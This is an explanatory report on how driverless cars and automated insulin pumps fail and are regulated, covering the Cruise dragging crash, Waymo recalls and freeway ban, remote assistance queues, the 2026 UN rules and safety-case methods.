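On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman, and the impact threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked hard but hit her too. It stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to about 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise gave the technical cause in a recall filing that November to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The car's collision software had classified the crash as a side impact, so it commanded the car to pull over out of traffic when the car should have stayed where it was. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the software had lost track of the woman's position just before the impact and placed her beside the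 car instead of in front of it. Her legs were in view of one of the car's cameras the whole time. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them as part of a person.

The rule was reasonable, since a human driver would also be expected to clear the lane after a light scrape along the side. But it assumed that nobody was under the car or touching it, and the software treated the lack of a tracked pedestrian as evidence of this. The signalling system at Joo Koon similarly treated a track as clear, wrongly, because it had no record of three of the train cars standing on it. If a pedestrian is in front of a car just before a collision and then disappears from its sensors, she is most likely underneath it.

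A stricter rule would keep the car still after any collision until something confirms that the space around and under it is empty. A remote worker could confirm this from the camera images, but the Cruise car began to pull over before anyone had time to look. The rule would leave more cars stopped in traffic after trivial collisions. That seems acceptable on a city street, where the following driver in the example can stop in 30 metres, but harder to justify on a freeway.

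Cruise updated the software on 950 cars and told NHTSA that the new version would have kept the car stationary in this crash. It estimated that, without the update, a similar event with a risk of serious injury could recur once in 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving 50,000 miles a year each would cover 50 million miles a year, so without the update it could expect between one such event every two years and five a year. By the rule of three, updated cars would have to drive 300 million miles without a recurrence to show that the new rate is below one in 100 million miles. Most of the evidence for the fix therefore has to come from replaying the crash and variations of it in simulation.

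The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, saying in part that Cruise had not disclosed the dragging. Cruise at first said it had shown officials the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate later found that a poor internet connection had interfered with the video in meetings with regulators, and that Cruise's staff had not pointed out the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

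### Remote advice and remote driving

Remote workers can help a stopped car in two ways. In remote advice, the worker answers a question or suggests a path, and the car still drives itself. In remote driving, the worker controls the steering and speed.

Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, told Senator Ed Markey in a February 2026 letter that its remote workers give advice, which the car may accept or reject. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* summarizes the letter, which describes an exception in which a trained worker can move a blocked car forward to clear a lane, at up to 2 mph and with the steering at fixed angles. Waymo said it had never used this tool outside training.

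Letting the car reject advice is a form of run-time assurance in which the car checks a person's command. If a worker suggests a path through a gap and the car detects a cyclist in it, the car can reject that path. This protects only against dangers that the car detects. The Cruise car had already assessed pulling over as safe, so it would presumably have accepted advice to pull over.

Remote driving removes that check unless the designers keep the car's own collision avoidance active. It also depends on the radio link. If sending video and commands takes 0.3 seconds in total, a car moving at 9 mph (4 m/s) travels an extra 1.2 metres before the worker can brake for an obstacle. If the link fails while the worker is driving, the car needs a fallback action of its own, whereas a car waiting for advice has usually already stopped.

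Tesla's robotaxis allow remote driving. UA.News, citing an analysis by the news site Electrek, reports that Tesla's crash reports to NHTSA include five collisions that happened after a remote operator had taken control. In Austin in July 2025, an operator drove a car over a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph after a Tesla employee on board had been unable to get it moving. In January 2026, another car in Austin hit a construction barrier at 9 mph, and in May one in Houston hit a tree stump. In August, while squeezing through narrow spaces, one car touched a parked SUV in Dallas at about 0.4 mph and another hit a dumpster in an Austin alley at about 1 mph. Both August reports list only property damage and no passengers on board.

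These five collisions are among 36 robotaxi incidents that Tesla has reported. It is hard to judge from that share how dangerous remote driving is, because Tesla does not publish how often remote operators take control. Five collisions would be one in 100 takeovers if operators had taken control 500 times, but one in 10,000 if they had done so 50,000 times. Operators also take over mostly when a car is already stuck, often in a tight space, so even an accurate collision rate would be higher than for ordinary driving. It would be more useful to compare remote driving with other ways of moving the same stuck cars, such as giving the car remote advice or sending a driver to the scene.

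An opinion article in Streetsblog argues that regulators should know what a remote worker may authorize, how the company logs those actions, and how quickly it can withdraw the worker's authority. A complete log would also provide the missing count of takeovers.

### When many cars ask at once

A few remote workers can support a large fleet because cars rarely need help at the same time. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left many traffic signals dark, and Waymo's cars began asking for help all at once. Waymo later said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests created a backlog, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

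An example with invented numbers shows how quickly such a backlog can form. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, each car sends one request an hour, and a helper needs 30 seconds to answer. The average number of busy helpers is

1,000 × 1 × 30 / 3,600 ≈ 8.3

The company needs a few more helpers than that, because requests sometimes coincide. With 12 on duty and requests at random times, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of less than two seconds.

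During a power cut, each car might need help at 20 junctions an hour. Answering every request promptly would then keep about 167 helpers busy, but the 12 on duty can answer only 24 requests a minute between them. Each car drives for about two and a half minutes between requests, so only about 60 cars are driving at any moment (24 × 2.5). Another 12 are getting help, and the remaining 928 are waiting. At 24 answers a minute, each waits about 39 minutes.

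| Illustrative fleet of 1,000 cars | Ordinary hour | Power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Requests each car would send per hour | 1 | 20 |
| Helpers needed to keep up | about 8 | about 167 |
| Average wait with 12 helpers | under 2 seconds | about 39 minutes |
| Cars waiting at any moment | fewer than 1 | about 930 |

The real wait could be even longer, because stopped cars block junctions and create new problems for the cars behind them. Keeping 167 helpers on duty for a rare event would be expensive, and a larger power cut could overwhelm them too.

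Sending fewer requests is more practical. In the example, 12 helpers can handle at most 1.44 requests per car per hour, so the fleet would have to cut its requests by about 93%. Many requests during a power cut are for the same information, so one person could establish that the signals in a district are out and send that information to every car. Waymo announced a roughly similar fix, saying it was giving its cars specific information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. The company said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when it began operating, and that they no longer suited the size of its fleet.

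Fewer confirmations also mean fewer chances for a person to catch a mistake. If helpers had corrected the car at one dark signal in 1,000, removing the confirmations would have left about seven mistakes uncorrected over 7,000 crossings. If helpers almost never corrected it, the confirmations mostly added delay. Before removing them, a company should check its own records to see how often helpers corrected the car.

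At least 100 robotaxis stopped in the road in Wuhan, China, in 2026. Stopping may be the right fallback action for a single car, but a hundred stopped cars can block the streets that ambulances and recovery crews need. If a shared fault also prevents remote workers from moving the cars, someone has to go to each one. Ten technicians who each need 20 minutes per car, including travel, would take more than three hours to clear 100 cars. A hazard analysis of a single car would not find this problem, so designers also have to ask what happens when the whole fleet takes its fallback action at once, and whether each car can at least leave the lane without outside help.

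### Instructions from police and firefighters

Police officers, firefighters and road workers can override normal traffic rules, and a robotaxi has to recognize when they do. On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless vehicles that it had found a clear pattern of the vehicles interfering with law enforcement and other first responders. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (Moon, 2026) mentions a robotaxi that blocked an ambulance in Austin.

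In the letter, NHTSA rejects the defence that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases" and calls the failure to handle them a "functional insufficiency". The safety case for a car that drives in a city cannot exclude emergency scenes from the operational design domain, because the car cannot know in advance which street will have a fire. NHTSA gave no incident count or rate per mile, so the letter does not show whether the problem is growing faster than the fleets. The agency called developers to meetings by the end of the month to present their solutions. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* adds that the agency has begun work on national performance standards for automated vehicles and on its first major safety guidance for their developers since 2017.

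Stopping can be the wrong response to an emergency. A car that stops in front of a fire engine may have reached a minimal risk condition as its system defines it, but the crew needs it to move. A remote worker may be able to help if the request doesn't wait in a queue, since even a thirty-second delay that would be short for a passenger is long for a paramedic.

A crash on 8 May 2026 shows how a car can obey an instruction to stop and then move off too early. A police officer directing traffic by hand at a junction signalled a Waymo car to stop. According to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*, which draws on Waymo's recall filing, the car stopped completely at the line. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward into a vehicle that came out from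 behind a large obstruction.

The trigger and the fallback action both worked, but the release condition was faulty. The car resumed normal driving when it could no longer detect the officer, although nobody had waved it on. As with the pedestrian in the Cruise crash, the software treated someone it could no longer detect as gone. A latched protocol would have held the car until the officer released it. But an officer may walk off without doing so, so the car needs a second way to be released, such as a request to a remote worker after a set time.

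Waymo's cars had a similar problem with school buses. In the US, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and wait until it turns them off. Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes cars that stopped or began to stop for a bus and then set off again while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo had designed the cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses, and that aim could conflict with waiting for a stopped bus.

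Waymo updated the software in late 2025. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update had worked, and that most of the violations happened after Waymo said the update was installed. The inquiry covers nearly 3,000 cars. The update did not end the violations, but we cannot tell whether it reduced their rate without knowing how many buses the cars met before and after it.

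Waymo began sending out a software fix for hand signals in mid-September 2026 and finished updating every car on 6 November. It filed the recall on 19 November. A recall of this kind puts the defect and the remedy on record with the regulator without taking cars off the road.

The car also has to decide whom to obey. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan asks what should happen if a person who is not a police officer waves a car through a red light. One answer is that the car could accept a signal to stop from almost anyone, because a false one usually causes only a delay. It would accept a signal to go only from someone it recognizes as an official, and only if its own sensors show a clear path. The drawback is that anyone could then immobilize a robotaxi by raising a hand.

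### Closed freeway lanes

Remote help is harder to rely on at freeway speeds. At 65 mph (29 m/s), a car covers about 870 metres in the 30 seconds that a helper needed in the earlier example. If it has driven into a construction zone, it may pass the workers before anyone answers. The car has to recognize the closure itself, or at least slow down while it waits.

Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to stop and ask for help in spring 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the company's account. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane. In some cases the software had failed to recognize the construction zone, and in others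 it had given more weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

Twelve of these 13 entries happened on two days. Seven human drivers would be unlikely to make the same mistake at nearby closures on the same day, but cars that run the same software tend to repeat each other's errors. If the operator notices in time that a car has entered a closure, it can close that stretch of road to the rest of its fleet.

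Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles. The new software recognized construction zones better, gave them higher priority over other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that the car might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance and to make more remote assistance available if a car entered one. It began resuming freeway driving on 25 June.

The problem came back in the autumn. Waymo's next filing, quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), lists at least eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo car in San Francisco came up behind a traffic break and tried to pass the police cars running it. In a traffic break, police cars with flashing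 lights weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder, and *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

Waymo released another update on 6 November so that its cars would encounter closed lanes less often. Three days later, three more cars entered lanes closed off with cones. On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes the agency's reasons, including that the November incidents followed an earlier restriction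 and corrective actions taken after the May incidents.

The ban applies only in California, but Waymo stopped commercial freeway rides in every market that had them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) cites a spokesperson as saying the company did so on the day of the ban. In its second filing of 19 November, Waymo recalled its automated driving system over the closed lanes. Like the hand-signal recall, this one appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. As an interim remedy, Waymo is keeping the cars off freeways while it works on a permanent one.

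Waymo replied that none of the closed-lane events in the new filing had caused a collision or an injury, and described the recalls as standard steps in testing and refining its technology. Eleven entries without a collision are weak evidence of safety, because they are compatible with a collision in almost one in four. The people most at risk are workers on foot, who expect cones to keep traffic out. Waymo also points to its low overall rate of serious crashes, but that rate could be low even if the risk in construction zones were high, because those zones make up a small part of the miles driven.

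Taking the cars off freeways removes the hazard at once and does not depend on the software recognizing anything. In safety-case terms, Waymo has narrowed the operational design domain because it could not support the safety claim for part of that domain. The drawback is longer trips on city streets, where the cars meet more pedestrians and junctions.

To lift the ban, the DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. A short period without incidents would not provide it, because incidents come in clusters, when several cars meet the same closure, and a fleet might go two weeks without meeting a difficult one. If incidents were independent, two weeks without one would be good evidence that the rate had fallen from eight in 37 days. Counting how many closures the cars encounter and how many they enter would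 be more informative. If they encountered 300 varied closures and entered none, the rule of three would put the entry rate below about 1%. At that rate, a large fleet could still enter several closures a month.

Waymo is continuing its freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel. If a specialist takes over before the car reaches the cones, the company has to work out from the recording whether the car would have stopped by itself.

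## The 2026 United Nations rules for driverless vehicles

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum in Geneva adopted the first global rules for driverless vehicles. The rules require a manufacturer to argue, with evidence, that its automated driving system is safe enough, but they are much less clear about how much evidence is enough. Every regulator of driverless vehicles faces some version of this question. Before California lifts its freeway ban, for example, Waymo has to show that its cars can handle construction zones, and the regulator has to decide what would count as showing it.

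### One set of requirements under two treaties

The forum belongs to the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). It voted twice on the same requirements because countries have joined two different vehicle treaties. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) describes both votes.

| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
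| Treaty | 1958 agreement, 62 parties | 1998 agreement |
| Vote | unanimous, with more than half the parties taking part | 13 countries, including the US, Canada and China |
| Approval | an authority in one country approves the vehicle type | each country uses its own system |
| Recognition abroad | other parties accept the approval | none |

Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheelers. It is not yet in force. In a treaty notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) calls it a draft that will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months. Blocking it would take objections from 13 of the 62 parties. Otherwise it takes effect at the end of January 2027, except in countries that object or opt out. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* wrongly forecast in June that the rules would apply within about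 a month.

The Global Technical Regulation does not bind manufacturers by itself. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each party is expected to start the process of putting some or all of it into national law, or to explain in writing why it can't. The law firm Sidley Austin thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*). China has moved faster, publishing a mandatory standard on the day of the treaty notice. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules, that standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028.

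### What a manufacturer has to show

The rules require an automated driving system to be free from unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". This is a higher standard than matching the average driver, because the average crash rate includes people who are drunk, tired or speeding. If careful drivers crash half as often as the average, a system that only matches the average does not meet the standard. But there is no agreed figure for how often careful drivers crash, and the rules do not include one.

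A safety management system must cover the whole life of the product, from design to cars in service, and auditors must check it. It sets out, for example, who can stop a software release and what the company must retest after a change. In the Hong Kong metro collision, a software change had disabled the routine that rebuilt the conflict zones, and an audit of how the contractor handled changes might have exposed the weakness earlier.

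The manufacturer also has to write a safety case, support it with simulation, track tests and road tests, and show that the simulator's results are credible. If a simulated car stops from 20 m/s in 50 metres on a wet road but the real car needs 58, a million simulated wet-weather trips provide little evidence about collisions until someone corrects the braking model. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the US car industry, complained that the draft on which the United States invited comments was so detailed that manufacturers would have to document the qualifications of individual simulation staff.

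After the cars go into service, the manufacturer must monitor them, report certain events to the authorities and use what it learns to revise the safety case. Each car carries a recorder for safety-related data.

Several provisions on driving behaviour address failures from earlier accidents. When a collision is unavoidable, the system must aim to make it less severe. Uber's test car in Tempe was not designed to brake hard in that situation. After a collision, the draft requires the car to stay where it is unless a road safety agent, such as a police officer, directs it to move. This would have kept the Cruise car from dragging the woman underneath it. The Alliance objects that in parts of the United States such an agent may take a long time to arrive. The objection is most serious when the car has stopped on a freeway.

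### One branch of a safety case

An example claim is that a driverless taxi reaches a minimal risk condition when its main sensor, a laser scanner on the roof, fails. The numbers below are invented, but the UN draft prescribes the structure of claim, argument and evidence.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | If the scanner fails on a city street at up to 20 m/s, the car stops without hitting anything. |
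| Argument | The car detects the failure and starts braking within 0.5 s. At 4 m/s² it then needs 10 + 50 = 60 m to stop. Its cameras can detect a person farther away than that. |
| Evidence | In 300 tests, engineers switched the scanner off and the car reacted in time. Track tests confirmed the braking. The cameras detected a test dummy at 80 m. |
| Defeater | Unless heavy rain shortens the range of the cameras. |

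A defeater is a reason why the argument might fail. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone that can fly safely in the current wind unless there is unexpected turbulence higher up. In the taxi's case, engineers might measure the cameras in heavy rain and find that they detect the dummy only at 45 metres. The claim is then false at 20 m/s. It holds again if the car slows to 17 m/s in heavy rain, because it then needs 8.5 + 36 ≈ 45 metres to stop. This new speed limit requires evidence that the car can recognize heavy rain.

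Another defeater is that the 300 tests covered only scanners that had lost power. By the rule of three, they put the chance of missing that kind of failure below about 1%. But a scanner half covered in mud still sends data, and the car may treat the missing half of the picture as an empty street. More tests with the power off would not address this, so engineers would need to test dirty, misaligned and frozen scanners.

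The claim also doesn't cover where the car stops, so a reviewer could accept every line in the table and still have no reason to think that the car will avoid stopping on a level crossing. A full safety case would need a separate branch for that, and hundreds of others. Engineers often draw the branches as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) notes that this notation links claims with evidence and context.

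UL 4600, a voluntary standard that the American organization Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, also calls for a safety case. It is largely a long list of topics that the safety case must address, so it is useful for finding branches that nobody has thought of, such as the dirty scanner. Like the UN rules, it sets no numerical pass mark. The main difference is that under Regulation 185 an authority assesses the finished safety case and can refuse to approve the vehicle, and the manufacturer is legally required to report what happens afterwards. A company can use UL 4600 to build its safety case and then submit it for UN approval.

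### Stops in unsafe places

The UN rules use the term "mitigated risk condition" for the minimal risk condition. The manufacturer must report when a car needed to reach this condition and failed. In April 2026, the engineering association SAE wrote in *ADS: Annex 3-Failure to achieve an MRC* that the text of the rules did not require a report if the car stopped in an unsafe place or came into conflict with other traffic on the way there. The text also did not define an unsafe place.

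Suppose a fleet makes 1,000 such stops in a year. In 5 cases the car fails to reach the condition, and in another 200 it stops in a live traffic lane. The regulator receives five reports under this heading and could conclude that the fallback works 99.5% of the time. Crash reports would reveal some of the 200 stops in live lanes, but not a car that stands beyond a bend for ten minutes without being hit. This is a strange result because the duty on the car is stricter. SAE wrote in another April proposal, *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), that systems with and without a human fallback must both aim to stop in a safe location when they leave their operational design domain.

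The gap seems to remain in the final text. UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) lists changes to the fallback requirements and data recording among the last amendments, but none to this reporting duty. In October the United Kingdom still listed reporting after such a stop among the open questions, along with the definition of the condition.

The UN rules specify a trigger, a fallback action and a safe state, but no release condition for leaving that state. The UK's list of problems with the rules, summarized in the GlobalAutoRegs record of the October meeting, includes the lack of any provision for reactivating the system once a fault has cleared. *Automated vehicles* (2026) observes that the main car safety standards cover the drive only until the vehicle is standing still. Waymo's cars that set off again in front of school buses show why a release condition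 is needed.

Two more October proposals address problems that appear only when many cars stop. The European Commission wants manufacturers to have an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures, and the UK suggests considering requirements for what a car does when expected remote help doesn't arrive. Both problems had already come up during San Francisco's power cut and the stoppage in Wuhan.

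### Handing control to a person

Some systems can ask a person in the car to take over. The rules call this person the fallback user, and distinguish features that need one from features that do not, such as a robotaxi's. If a feature needs one, the system must keep checking that the fallback user is awake and correctly seated. Before completing a handover, it must also check that the user is "suitably engaged", which includes looking at the part of the scene that matters for driving.

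It is less clear what happens if the user never becomes engaged. In *The UN GTR for ADS*, the software company AUTOCRYPT interprets the rules as requiring the car to fall back to a mitigated risk condition if the user does not respond. In October 2026, however, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed adding this requirement for when the time for the handover runs out, which suggests they did not think the text already stated it plainly. The Chinese standard does require such a manoeuvre from systems that rely on a fallback user.

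Under the proposal, the car ends the handover when time runs out, falls back, and tells the user why. If the user asked to drive but did not take the wheel, the car could instead keep driving itself.

The car also needs enough time to offer a handover. Suppose it is travelling at 30 m/s, gives the user ten seconds to respond, and then brakes at 4 m/s² if nobody does. It covers 300 metres during the handover and another 112 metres while stopping. If it detects a blocked road 250 metres ahead, it cannot wait the full ten seconds. The same group therefore proposed that a car without enough time should skip the handover and go straight to its fallback.

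Their other proposals would change what the handover involves:

- The car keeps safe control until the handover is complete and reduces its control gradually as the user takes over. It can increase it again if the vehicle starts to respond unsafely, much as Guardrails does on the X-62.
- Films and other entertainment that the car allowed during automated driving stop when the handover begins.
- The user must be in a position to operate the controls, and must have shown an appropriate response to the handover.

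The last of these is the most important, because a rule that checks only gaze and posture would have passed many of the drivers who hit an obstacle in the experiment by Victor, Tivesten and colleagues. Requiring a response is a better test, although a driver can turn the wheel slightly without having understood the situation. The countries have proposed these ideas for the next phase of the UN work, from 2026 to 2028, and the adopted rules do not include them.

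### What the miles driven can show

A simpler way to judge a driverless car would be to count its crashes. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organization RAND calculated how far the cars would have to drive. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet does no worse, the rule of three requires

3 / (1.09 / 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

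without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years.

That distance, 275 million miles, once seemed out of reach for any company. By September 2025, Waymo alone had reported 127 million miles without a driver. The Straits Times cites the International Energy Agency's count of 8,000 robotaxis in China and the United States after fleets more than doubled in 2025. If each drives 50,000 miles a year, the combined fleet would cover 275 million miles in about eight months.

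This does not settle RAND's question. The miles come from different companies whose systems have little in common, and each company has changed its software many times. The 275-million-mile requirement also assumes no deaths. With one death, it rises to about 435 million miles. To measure the death rate to within 20%, a fleet would have to record about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

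Deciding which deaths to count is also hard. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco ran into vehicles waiting at traffic lights, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. No driver in the Waymo's position could have prevented the death. Leaving such deaths out would bias the comparison in the robotaxi's favor, because the human rate includes deaths of every kind. Counting every fatal crash that a company's cars are involved in would bias it against the robotaxi. If two cars crash and one person dies, the national statistics record one death for the miles of both cars, but the company records a whole death against its own miles. The comparison has to use the rate at which human-driven cars are involved in fatal crashes, which is higher than 1.09.

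Injuries are much more common than deaths, so differences in injury rates can be detected sooner. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, compared 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with police records of human crashes in the same areas. They left out freeways and weighted the human data towards the streets where Waymo drives most. The robotaxis had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse, and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions.

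Serious crashes are still so few that chance can affect the comparison between robotaxis and human drivers. If robotaxis had 2 over a distance in which human drivers would have had 13, the measured reduction would be 85%, but the true reduction could be anywhere from about 44% to 98%. Even a 44% reduction would be a large improvement.

Another possible weakness is that people do not report every crash to the police. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re avoided this problem in 2024 by comparing liability claims, which other people make when they hold the car's owner responsible. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in the same areas, and 90% fewer than the newest of those cars, so its newer vehicles explain little of the difference. However, Waymo had only two injury claims, and Waymo staff co-wrote both studies.

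Together, these results are good evidence that Waymo's cars injured fewer people on city streets than human drivers did. However, they do not compare the cars with a competent and careful driver, which is the standard in the UN rules. They also exclude freeways, so they could not have revealed the problem with closed lanes.

Near misses provide even more data. The European Commission presented the UN working group with a study of recorded human driving that contained 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The study tested how well simple measures separate crashes from normal driving. Distance to the vehicle ahead ranked a random crash as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving 88% of the time. But normal driving is so much more common than crashing that most of the alarms from such a measure would be false. Robotaxis may also fail in different ways than people do, so the measure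 would need to be checked on robotaxi data before a regulator relied on it.

### Whether an argument can replace a test

Traditional vehicle rules specify a test, such as braking from a given speed within a given distance, and the vehicle passes or fails. According to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the new rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria.

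One problem is that a manufacturer writes a safety case to get a product approved, so its engineers tend to look for evidence that supports the claims. This happened with the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft, one of which exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the Nimrod's safety case had become a paperwork exercise, prepared by people who assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for decades.

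Searching for defeaters is supposed to counteract this, but the same team can search half-heartedly. Gohar and colleagues warn that undocumented defeaters make it possible to game an audit and create false confidence. From 46 papers, they derived 16 things to record about each defeater, including who raised it, what that person knew about the subject, why the team accepted or dismissed it, and what risk remains. An auditor could then see that a team had dismissed the muddy scanner in one line. The researchers have applied the method to two cases but have not yet shown that it makes safety cases more honest.

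An outside reviewer would help more than an internal one. The UN draft requires an independent review but, as the Alliance notes, does not say whether the reviewer must come from outside the company. The Alliance wants to allow reviewers from a separate part of the company, to protect trade secrets and because few people are qualified. Boeing's assumption about three-second responses passed through its own safety process, and a reviewer with no stake in the aircraft's schedule would have had more freedom to question it.

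The other objection, which the Alliance makes in detail, is that nobody can tell what a passing safety case looks like. The manufacturer has to consider "reasonably foreseeable" situations, but the draft does not specify how many scenarios are enough. The requirement that driving behaviour "shall not cause collisions" is absolute, though no sensor or brake is perfect. The Alliance has an interest in lighter rules, but some governments have found similar problems. The UK reported in October that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment provision, and vice versa.

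The Alliance would rather rely on the principle of "absence of unreasonable risk" until researchers can measure how a careful driver performs. But that principle is no easier to measure, and it would give manufacturers more freedom without giving regulators a clearer standard.

The argument for accepting some vagueness is that a fixed list of tests misses rare events. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of unusual situation, and a car meets each kind once in 10 million miles on average. It will then meet one of them about every 1,000 miles. A test programme with 200 scenarios covers 2% of them, and a manufacturer that knows the list can train its system to pass those tests. A police officer hidden for a moment by crossing traffic would probably not have been on any list. Japan has pointed out that when a single AI model does everything from perception to decision, engineers have trouble reproducing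 the system's behaviour or finding the cause of an accident. Passing one version of a test is therefore weaker evidence that such a system will pass the next.

The two approaches work best together, and the UN rules allow for this. Authorities can run their own confirmatory tests, but the draft leaves that decision to each country. Tests whose details the manufacturer does not know in advance would be a good check on a persuasive safety case. Regulators could also ask manufacturers to commit to numbers before collecting evidence, for example that the car will miss fewer than 1% of scanner failures. The evidence could then show that the safety case fails, which removes much of the objection to it.

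### Federal rules in the United States

US law makes the UN approach hard to adopt. Federal vehicle standards must be objective and measurable, and manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so no federal authority approves a safety case before a car goes on sale. The existing standards do not explicitly address driverless systems, and *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) describes the states as the main authorities over how the vehicles operate on public roads. That is why California could ban Waymo from its freeways even though other states did not.

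NHTSA is working on several parts of a federal framework. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) examines how 81 existing standards apply to unconventional designs, since a rule about where the driver's controls go makes little sense for a car without any. The agency is also renewing, in a shorter form, its requirement to report crashes of automated vehicles. In Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in February 2026, would widen the agency's authority and replace many state rules with federal ones.

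NHTSA is also developing new safety guidance. On 31 July 2026 it opened a year of public comment on the topics, which include safety cases, remote assistance, work zones, emergency responders and behaviour after a crash. The agency plans to publish drafts chapter by chapter and then combine them. The guidance will be voluntary. National performance standards would be binding, but in January 2025 NHTSA wrote that the data, methods and metrics to support them did not yet exist.

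## Automated insulin delivery

An insulin pump can harm its user by stopping, unlike a driverless car, which can usually stop safely when something goes wrong. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that moves glucose from the blood into cells, so they have to take it for life. An automated insulin delivery system automates part of this treatment. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, a control program calculates how much insulin the person needs, and a pump delivers it through a thin tube.

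### Why there is no safe off switch

Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, or low blood glucose. The brain runs on glucose, so a severe low can make someone collapse within the hour. Without insulin, glucose rises and the body breaks down fat for energy, which releases acids into the blood. Pumps hold only fast-acting insulin, so users have almost no reserve once delivery stops, and within hours they can develop ketoacidosis, which can kill. Turning the pump off therefore reduces the risk of hypoglycaemia but creates a risk of ketoacidosis. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized one of these systems in 2019, it warned that wrong, delayed or lost commands could lead to either condition, according to MobiHealthNews.

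Delays make both dangers harder to avoid. The sensor measures glucose in the fluid under the skin, which lags behind blood glucose and which *Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting* calls a noisy proxy for it. If blood glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL a minute and the sensor is ten minutes behind, then when the sensor reads 90, blood glucose is already at 70, the bottom of the usual target range of 70 to 180 mg/dL. Insulin also acts slowly, and the pump cannot remove a dose that will keep working for hours.

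### Forecasts and limits

The control program therefore has to act on a forecast. The simplest one extends the current trend in a straight line:

forecast = glucose now + rate of change × 30 minutes

With a threshold of 70 mg/dL, predictive suspension works like this:

| Glucose now (mg/dL) | Change per minute | Forecast | Insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | −0.5 | 95 | continues |
| 110 | −1.5 | 65 | stops |
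| 75 | +0.5 | 90 | continues |

A rule based only on the current reading would treat the first two cases alike. But the forecast is sensitive to noise. If one reading is 3 mg/dL too high and the next, five minutes later, is 3 mg/dL too low, the calculated rate of change is 1.2 mg/dL per minute too low and the forecast is 39 mg/dL too low. Designers can reduce this error by averaging over more readings, but the system then responds more slowly.

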